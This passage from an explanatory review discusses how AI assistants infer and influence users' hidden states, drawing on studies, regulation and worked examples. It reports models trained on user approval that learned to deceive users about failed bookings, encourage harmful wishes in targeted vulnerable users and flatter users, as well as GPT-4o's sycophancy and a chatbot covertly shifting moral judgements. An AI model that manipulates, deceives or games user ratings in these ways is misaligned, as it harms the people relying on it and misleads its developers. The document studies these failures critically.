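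They prove with a small example that ignoring such states can make an assistant perform worse. In terms of the patient, suppose she wants plain instructions until she first sounds worried, and reassurance from then on. Her first message is calm, and each later one is equally likely to sound calm or worried. If her third message is calm, an assistant that looks only at that message can't tell whether she has been calm throughout or sounded worried in her second. Each case occurs in a quarter of conversations, and any response is wrong for one of them, so the assistant satisfies her at most 75% of the time. An assistant that remembers the conversation can satisfy her every time.

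Most chatbots take the earlier conversation into account, so this failure is easy to avoid. Learning how the internal state works from ratings alone is harder. To make that possible, Kausik and colleagues assume that what has been said and done so far completely determines the person's state, through a rule the system doesn't know. That assumption would not hold for a patient who is irritable because she slept badly.

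They also show that the timing of feedback can matter a great deal. Their example is a combination lock that clicks after each correct digit. With four digits and ten options for each, someone who listens for the clicks needs at most 40 tries. If the lock gives no sign until the whole combination is right, there are 10,000 combinations to search. A single rating at the end of a conversation is like the silent lock, because it doesn't show where the conversation went wrong for the patient. Asking her after every message would give more information, but the requests themselves might annoy her.

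## What happens when the system can change the person or the person's reports?

An assistant that talks to a patient for months also affects her, and her ratings can rise even if she is no better off. Suppose she rates her life at 5 out of 10, and six months later at 7. The assistant may have helped her make friends, so that her life improved. It may have learned to ask for the rating just after paying her a compliment, which changes her report and nothing else. Or it may have persuaded her to expect less from life, which changes the standard she judges by. Measures of trust and comprehension are open to the same three effects:

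| | Improves the state | Changes only the report | Changes the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | It tells her how often it is wrong about drug combinations, and she starts checking those with a pharmacist | It apologises just before asking for a rating, and she politely gives it a 7 | She comes to think that nobody needs to check advice that sounds confident |
| Comprehension | A picture of the morning and evening doses makes the instruction clear to her | It rehearses the test question with her, and she recites the answer | She comes to think that understanding a medicine only means knowing when to take it |
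| Flourishing | It helps her find a walking group, and she makes friends | It pays her a compliment, then asks how her life is going | It persuades her that friends matter less than she thought |

As a rough model, her rating of her life might be

rating = state − standard + slant

where the slant covers politeness, mood and anything else that affects only the answer. A rise of 2 points could come from any of the three terms, and more ratings won't separate them. Counting how often she sees friends would help to show whether her life had changed. To check her standard, a researcher could ask her to rate her life of six months ago again. If she now gives that a 7 as well, her standard has probably dropped, although she may also remember the time differently.

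There is some evidence that chatbots can change people's standards. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that was secretly instructed to shift their judgement, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. Where the first chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 two weeks later. Ratings of the other acts barely changed.

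These shifts may be partly an artefact of the design. The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below, and extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people repeat them. The comparison acts started near the middle on average, so they would not show this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but choosing the direction of the argument at random would have been a better safeguard. People found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that people did not notice the influence, though asking them directly would have given stronger evidence.

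### Which version of the person should judge?

If a system can change what someone wants, its designer has to decide which wants count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds this problem to the standard model of decisions over time. Its model includes both the state of the world and the person's cognitive state θ, meaning anything that affects how they judge the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and each value of θ has its own reward function.

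In their simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob has two possible cognitive states. In his natural state, he scores being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further theory at +100. If the system then stops, he returns to his natural state. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume that doing nothing scores 0 in his natural state.

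A designer could add up the scores over H steps in three ways:

Initial preferences: Σ R(aₜ; θ₀)

Current preferences: Σ R(aₜ; θₜ)

Final preferences: Σ R(aₜ; θ_H)

Here aₜ is the action at step t, and the θ after the semicolon is the version of Bob who scores it. If Bob starts in his natural state and the system shows him a conspiracy theory at every step, the totals are:

| Steps | By initial preferences | By current preferences | By final preferences |
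|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | −200 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | −300 | 100 | 300 |

Doing nothing throughout scores 0 by all three methods. Bob's initial preferences therefore always favour leaving him alone, and his final ones always favour converting him. His current preferences favour converting him only if there are at least three steps, because the system needs time to make up for the first loss.

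Each method permits something objectionable. Scoring by final preferences permits any influence that the person will approve of afterwards. Scoring by current preferences permits a system to make people easier to please, if it plans far enough ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this second result for a person who has two possible cognitive states and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the average score after the change would be higher than the best average without it, a system that plans over a long enough period will always cause the change.

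Serving people's initial preferences can lock them in, although it looks safer. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him one, and will convert him back if he changes his mind. Such a system can even change someone in a way that makes them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

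Developers often make these choices implicitly in how they train systems. Carroll and colleagues compare training a recommender on clicks to using current preferences, because people click on what they want at the time. Ordinary RLHF is closer to using final preferences, since people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Learning a reward model once and then optimising it over long conversations would be closer to using initial preferences. These comparisons are loose and depend on simplifying assumptions.

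Shortening the planning period doesn't reliably help. A recommender that looks only one step ahead isn't rewarded for using a step to convert Bob, but it is still rewarded for showing clickbait, which gets a click now and disappoints people later. Carroll and colleagues examine eight objectives and find that each can either encourage unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. Under their most cautious proposal, the system may act in a given way only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

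### Training a model on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model learns when it is rewarded for users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. It had conversations of only one or two turns with users played by other language models, which rated its replies. The researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process with the new version.

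| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim that it had succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after making the harmful choice | Leave out the risks, so that more users made that choice |
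| Politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in models from Google's Gemma 2 family, including one with 27 billion parameters.

In these first tests, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. For the therapy setting, the researchers then reduced the share of susceptible users to as little as 2%. The model learned to encourage harmful wishes in that group and gave everyone else sensible advice. If each user approves of only one kind of reply, giving everyone sensible advice would please 98% of users, but a model that can tell the groups apart can please them all. The susceptible users' background descriptions portrayed them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model learned to target them even without being told they were gullible.

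Ordinary tests would probably have missed this, because when 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. Written reasoning was more revealing. When a model trained with 10% susceptible users was made to write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, but quite often also showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive the user for that supposed benefit.

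Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed in examples from existing safety datasets, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, but this hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. The added examples improved benchmark scores, which could give a developer false confidence. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting.

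In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. The lies were a case of the deceptive inflation described earlier, because they changed what users believed about the booking. Questions like the one about the weather influence what users want, and that harm is harder for a filter to detect.

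All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made them reward bad behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that the setting with risky choices is unrealistic. The experiments therefore show how a system trained this way treats susceptible users, if any exist, but not how many real users would reward bad behaviour.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

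The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and has not published a test that isolates the effect of the ratings, so the incident is weaker evidence of causation than a controlled experiment.

There is clearer evidence about what OpenAI's checks missed. A small group of users who tried the new version before release seemed to like it, and the automated evaluations generally looked good, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the version because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision, promised to add such tests, and said it would block releases over behaviour problems even when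 user trials looked good.

An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change would help with flattery that people tire of. But as Bob's case shows, a system that plans over a longer period may also have more reason to change what satisfies people.

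### When users hand over their judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of such influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation could disempower the user. For example, Claude might confirm a user's delusion, give a verdict on whether a user's partner is abusive, or write every message a user sends in a romantic relationship.

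According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) and health (about 5%) than about software (under 1%). The researchers also found signs of actual harm, with people apparently adopting false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acting against their values in 0.018%. These last two figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

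The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received higher approval than average, but those with signs that users had acted against their values received lower approval. The labels partly explain the lower approval, since expressions of regret counted as signs. But people who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, so a developer who relied on complaints would probably miss these cases.

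People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Experiments avoid the second problem by comparing people given different replies. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had used a sycophantic model were less willing to repair a conflict than those who had used a non-sycophantic one. They also trusted the model more, rated its replies more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again.

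Developers don't have to train directly on such ratings. Sharma and colleagues used 360 invented prompts, designed to invite disempowering replies, to test a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. When they chose the reply it scored highest from up to 32 per prompt, the share of disempowering replies neither rose nor fell much.

All the rates depend on automated labels from Claude Opus 4.5. In a check, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. This test is lenient because the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a labeller that always answered "mild" would fail only on the severe cases. Labelling errors also matter more when events are rare. The reported rate of severe potential for distorted beliefs implies about 1,140 conversations out of 1.5 million. If the labeller wrongly marked just 1 ordinary conversation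 in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those would be false alarms.

The labeller was supposed to find users who treated Claude as an authority, but it also mistakenly flagged some who made Claude call them "Master". Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their figures as precise. They found that potential disempowerment became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but they can't tell whether this was because of changes in Claude, its users or the kinds of conversation people rate.

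### When is it acceptable to change someone?

Teachers and doctors change people too, and people often go to them for that reason. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main benefit of a tutoring or therapy chatbot, and that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome. Suppose the patient hates her first walk (−100) but enjoys every later one (+100), and goes back to disliking exercise if she stops. The arithmetic is the same as Bob's, yet most people would want the assistant to encourage her, so something other than the numbers must explain the difference.

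One proposed test is whether the person endorses the change afterwards. This judges the change by the person's final preferences, so Bob's conversion passes. Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. It learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, and she ends up content with a diet that would once have horrified her. Endorsement is weak evidence of help when manipulation produces it almost as reliably. If 90% of people who were helped endorse the change, and so do 85% of those who were manipulated, an endorsement raises the probability of help only from 50% to 51%. Regret can be more informative, though a patient may also regret good advice that turned out badly.

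Requiring consent in advance would rule out Bob's conversion and allow the walks if the patient had asked for encouragement. The requirement is less clear when people change their minds. In another version of the story, Alice tells the assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to ignore that and order fast food. If the assistant follows only her first instruction, it can overrule her indefinitely, but if it follows only her latest, she can't use it to resist temptation. An agreed way to cancel the first instruction, such as waiting a day, would be a reasonable compromise.

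Asking for influence isn't always informed consent. Anthropic says that users in its study generally asked for the verdicts and scripts, and that Claude usually obliged. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself, since patients reasonably defer to doctors. But a doctor controls both the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it, so doctors receive ethical training and have a duty to respect the patient's choices. A user who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband may not know how readily it agrees with people.

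The third test is whether the system uses truthful means. The invented booking and the confirmed delusion are wrong by this test, whatever the user thinks of them later. The test also counts against the robot that deliberately failed in order to correct people's trust, even though it was trying to prevent a serious mistake. This is probably the most useful of the three tests for a developer, because a reviewer can often check the system's statements against the facts without knowing what the user really values.

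But a system can mislead people without saying anything false. The weather in New York may really be bad, and every benefit that a chatbot lists for a risky choice may be real. The test has to cover omissions, such as the failed booking or the risks, and someone has to decide which omissions matter. This is easy for the booking, because the tool's log records the failure, but much harder when an assistant gives a lonely patient six true reasons to stay at home and none to go out.

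## How should a system act when it cannot be sure of the state?

An assistant that isn't sure whether a patient understands can sometimes act without finding out, because more evidence helps only if it could change what the assistant does next. Decision theorists call the expected improvement in the outcome from having that evidence the value of information.

Before the patient answers anything, the probability that she understands is 0.60. Suppose that ending the conversation while she doesn't understand carries a loss of 10, and that explaining again, which always works in this example, carries a loss of 2. Both losses are invented.

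| What the assistant learns | Chance of learning it | Belief that she understands | Expected loss from ending | Loss from explaining again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.60 | 4.00 | 2 |
| "Yes, I understand" | 0.85 | 0.67 | 3.29 | 2 |
| "No" | 0.15 | 0.20 | 8.00 | 2 |
| A correct restatement | 0.57 | 0.89 | 1.05 | 2 |
| A wrong restatement | 0.43 | 0.21 | 7.91 | 2 |

Ending is the better choice only if the belief is above 0.80. Neither a yes nor a no gets it there, so the assistant should explain again whatever she says, and asking "do you understand?" is worth nothing. A correct restatement does change the decision. If the assistant asks for one, the expected loss is

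0.57 × 1.05 + 0.43 × 2 ≈ 1.46

Asking the patient to restate the explanation lowers the expected loss from 2 to 1.46, so the restatement is worth up to 0.54. If the patient's time or annoyance would outweigh that, the assistant should skip it and explain again. Even a perfect test would be worth only 1.2, because 40% of patients would still need the second explanation.

These values depend heavily on the stakes. If the penalty for ending too early were 4 instead of 10, the assistant would end by default, a "no" would change that decision, and the yes-or-no question would be worth 0.18. The values also depend on the error rates. The restatement becomes worthless once about 32% of the patients who don't understand can still give a correct one, and results from the low-literacy patients in Davis's study suggest a figure above 50%.

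Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, propose that language-model agents use this calculation to decide when to interrupt a user with a question. They argue that a fixed confidence threshold needs retuning for every task, and that some existing methods ignore how much is at stake. In the patient's case, the threshold of 0.80 came directly from the two costs, but a person or a model still has to estimate them.

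Other methods choose the question that most reduces uncertainty. One such method, described in *CLAIM* (2026), has several language models answer a request before and after a simulated clarification and measures how much less their answers vary afterward. Applying the same idea to the patient's state gives about 0.09 bits of information for the yes-or-no question and 0.38 for the restatement. This correctly ranks the restatement higher, but it still gives the yes-or-no question a positive score when the assistant would explain again whatever the patient answered.

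Language models also tend to ask poor questions, such as "Do you understand?" According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), they default to generic, safe questions because their training examples reward fluent wording rather than how much a question would reveal.

### Asking and testing

The restatement is the core of teach-back, and there is reasonable evidence that teach-back improves patients' knowledge. *The impact of nursing intervention based on teach-back method on self-management behavior* compares two groups of 105 patients recovering from a tear in the aorta. With teach-back, 55% fully mastered what the nurses taught them and 96% reached at least basic mastery, compared with 40% and 89% under routine care.

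The evidence for teach-back is weaker for outcomes further removed from the conversation. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease*, a review, finds the most consistent improvements in knowledge, self-care and adherence to treatment, and less consistent ones in hospital readmissions and other clinical outcomes. Some studies are also hard to interpret. *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Hospitalization and Post-Discharge Needs* reports gains among 120 patients, but it compares scores before and after the intervention, and the patients also got a written summary.

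Clinicians asked the questions in both hospital studies, and patients may take less care over an answer they type to a chatbot. One doctor in *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients* worried that the method sounds condescending ("Tell me what I just told you"), and another guessed that about 20% of doctors use it. An assistant could say that it wants to check whether it explained things clearly, which is true and less insulting.

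Asking patients to restate instructions too often can make their answers less informative. Suppose a tenth of patients, tired of being asked, copy the instruction from the screen and paste it back. The value of a restatement then falls from 0.54 to 0.29, and if a fifth do this, it falls close to zero. The assistant would record more correct restatements than before and would end conversations it should have continued.

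A clinic's assistant probably has to save its questions for cases where the answer could change what it does, because patients aren't paid to answer them. Researchers usually pay people to answer frequent questions. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week nutrition trial in which participants logged their meals every day, messaged a chatbot at least five times a week and filled in a weekly mood questionnaire. They received a voucher each week and a double voucher at the end.

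### Choosing an action that suits several states

Explaining again has a loss of 2 whether or not the patient understood, which makes it useful when the error rates are in doubt. After a correct restatement, ending has an expected loss of 1.05 if 15% of patients who don't understand can restate the instruction, and 3.01 if 55% can. Compared with ending, explaining again raises the expected loss by 0.95 in the first case and lowers it by 1.01 in the second. Explaining again is a sensible choice unless the developer has good reason to believe the 15% figure.

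But it would be a bad rule to apply in every case. Some chance of misunderstanding always remains, so an assistant that always guarded against the worst possibility would never let the retired pharmacist go. The most cautious proposal for Bob had the same problem, since it didn't permit any action.

The trial of personal advice from an AI, mentioned earlier, used two measures of this kind (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). It gave all 2,302 participants information about mental health support at the end of each session, so nobody had to detect who needed it. A second model checked each of GPT-4o's replies and had GPT-4o rewrite any that seemed harmful. Without this check, 22 people would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply.

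Safety prompts telling GPT-4o to be careful did less. They slightly reduced the number of suggestions it made but had no detectable effect on harmful ones, which were rare anyway (0.09% of replies). The trial did not test whether the filter or the support information left anyone better off. A filter that ignores the user's state will also miss some harm, because "take a brisk walk" is good advice for most people but dangerous for someone with chest pain.

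### Separate scores, and one that nobody optimises

For their main result, Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into a single well-being score and compared people who had received personal advice with a control group who had chatted to the AI about hobbies. They also looked at two short scales for depression and anxiety that have clinical thresholds. On these, around 6–8% of people in each group got clearly worse. The advice doesn't seem to be the cause, because the rates were so similar across groups, but someone who saw only the average would not have known that anyone had got worse.

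Keeping scores separate makes a false alarm more likely. If a developer tracks ten independent measures and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The developer can handle this more easily by deciding in advance which declines would block a release. That also forces them to say what matters most, which they could avoid doing if they combined the scores into a total.

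A related proposal is to hold back one measure and never optimise it. If the ratings rise and the held-back measure doesn't, something has probably gone wrong with the ratings. The idea is plausible, but for assistants like the clinic's it is still mainly a proposal, and it works only if the two measures are wrong in different ways.

In the earlier example, the clinic picks the best-rated of 1,000 explanations. If a rating is 0.6 times benefit plus 0.8 times charm, and the two are independent, the winner's rating will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, with benefit at 1.9 and charm at 2.6. If the held-back measure is another survey that charm affects in the same way, it will also come out at 3.2 and seem to confirm the result. A pill count that follows benefit equally closely but isn't affected by charm would average only 1.2.

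Shared error may have affected the advice trial too. People who said they had followed the AI's advice also reported better well-being, but this link was just as strong among those who had only talked about hobbies, so it isn't good evidence that the advice helped. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that some people may be inclined to report both following advice and feeling better, perhaps because they think the study expects it.

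A held-back measure also becomes less reliable the more often developers reuse it. If a useless version of the assistant has a 5% chance of passing the check by luck, a developer who keeps discarding failures and trying again has a 64% chance of getting a useless version through within 20 attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰). The measure helps only if someone is willing to act on the result. The expert testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off provided roughly this kind of check, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

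### Randomising, then waiting

Randomly assigning people to different versions and measuring outcomes later addresses more of these problems than any other remedy, because it compares what happens to people under each version without needing a correct theory of their hidden states. The outcome measure still has to be sound.

The timing can change the answer. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later the difference had gone. A developer who looked only at the first result would have concluded that personal advice was harmful. (Everyone in this trial talked to an AI, so it can't show whether either conversation was better than none.)

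The comparison group matters just as much. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot meant to change how people think about a breakup. A month later, distress had fallen by an average of 9.84 points in the chatbot group and 7.26 in the control group. Without the control group, the chatbot would have seemed responsible for the whole 9.84-point drop, even though most people were getting over their breakups anyway. The chatbot group's advantage was smaller than at seven days, but the one-month analysis was exploratory and the evidence that the advantage faded is weak.

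Studies lose participants while waiting to measure later outcomes. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants for two to three weeks. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 155 of 183 people finished a three-week study, and 133 of those (73% of the original group) answered a survey four weeks later. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, for about a year without assigning them to any condition, and only 439 of 1,182 (37%) came back.

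The people who don't return for a follow-up can matter more to the result than the answers of those who do. If 37% of the original group return and 60% of them say they are better off, the true share of the original group could be anywhere from 22% to 85%. *Living with AI Companions* uses a statistical correction that models who returned, but such corrections rely on assumptions about why people left. The loneliest users may have stopped replying, or the happiest may have lost interest.

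The delay itself is also a problem. Luettgau and colleagues tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and published in November 2025, by which time developers had moved on to newer models. A clinic could reduce this problem by continuously running a small randomised comparison, but this would mean giving some patients a version it expects to be worse.

### Letting people see and correct the estimate

The dashboard of inferred user traits described earlier is the best evidence that people like to see what a system has inferred about them. Some products already offer a version of this, such as the well-being app in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), which gives users an AI-written weekly report on trends in their mood. A six-week randomised trial with US college students tested the app as a whole, so it can't isolate the report's effect.

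Seeing an estimate is different from being able to correct it, and a correction is only as reliable as the person's knowledge of the state. If the assistant displays "probably frightened" and the patient replies that she is in a hurry, she is very likely right. If it displays "probably doesn't understand the dose" and she replies that she does, her reply has the same weaknesses as her first "yes, I understand", so the assistant should offer her a quick test instead of accepting the correction.

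The law requires less than this. In guidelines from July 2026, the European Commission (2026) explains that organisations using emotion recognition must tell people about it by the time they are first exposed to it. For example, a pop-up before a computer game could state that the game records the player's face to capture emotions. The AI Act doesn't require the organisation to say why it does this, and the duty covers only the fact that the system is running, so the notice doesn't tell the player what the system inferred.

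### When should a system not infer at all?

If no possible estimate would change what the system does, the estimate has no value of information, and making it only creates a risk of misuse. A clinic that shows every patient a picture of the morning and evening doses doesn't need to guess who reads poorly.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain that the ban responds both to the scientific doubts described earlier and to the power that employers and schools have over people. The July 2026 amendments did not roll back any rules already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

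The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. Medical use means using approved medical devices or helping people with a condition such as autism. An employer may not use emotion recognition to look for burnout or depression, or to measure job satisfaction. Safety means protecting life and health, so monitoring the stress of someone who operates dangerous machinery may be lawful, but monitoring stress to prevent theft is not. Tiredness counts as a physical state, not an emotion, so the ban does not cover fatigue alarms for pilots and drivers.

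Whether a system may infer emotions depends on who the person is as well as what the system measures. A call centre may analyse customers' voices for anger but not its employees'. Someone may choose a language app that reads her emotions, but a school may not require her to use it. Fernando and colleagues' proposed framework for estimating firefighters' stress and emotion from bodily signals would presumably need the safety exception.

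The Commission reads the ban as not covering inference from written text. The prohibition mentions only systems "to infer emotions of a natural person", but the Act elsewhere defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, such as faces, voices or movements. The Commission applies that limit to the ban for consistency. A school's AI tutor could therefore infer that a student is frustrated from her message "this is pointless", but not from her typing rhythm or how hard she hits the keys.

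That is a strange place to draw the line if the worry is about power, because a manager can use an employee's misery against the employee however the software detected it. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the ban more broadly. Other laws, including data protection law, still apply to text.

The ban doesn't cover the clinic's assistant when it talks to patients. If it inferred emotion from their voices, it would count as high-risk, and the duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Inferring comprehension from patients' answers involves neither biometric data nor emotion.

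### Privacy and distress

Doubts about accuracy may fade as systems improve, but Bouchagiar's argument in *Leave Us Alone, But Also Let Us Be Opaque* would still apply, because on his view a more accurate system is more intrusive. He proposes a right to "opacity" that would keep the state out of people's unconscious and otherwise invisible emotions, however good the technology and however strong the public interest.

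He is writing about the police, and his argument is harder to apply to an assistant that a patient has chosen to consult. The patient may want the assistant to notice that she is frightened, but she may not expect it to work out from her phrasing that she is depressed, or to keep a record of that.

Ignoring distress can also do harm. Suppose she asks how many of her tablets would be dangerous. She may have taken a double dose by accident, or she may be thinking of killing herself. An assistant that refused to consider the second possibility could tell her how many and do nothing more to help. The Commission lists suicide prevention among the uses of emotion recognition. Luettgau and colleagues mention prominent cases in which people allege that conversations with chatbots contributed to severe distress, psychosis or suicide, but their own trial of one short conversation in the general population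 provides little evidence about people in crisis.

How sure a system needs to be depends largely on what happens after the inference. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves someone in danger, and a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations it flags 90 people who are in danger and 4,995 who aren't, so less than 2% of its flags are correct. That is enough to justify gently asking the person whether they are safe and giving them a number to call, which would also suit someone who had miscounted their tablets. If the flag instead went automatically to the person's employer or insurer, about 55 people who weren't in danger would be reported for every one who was.
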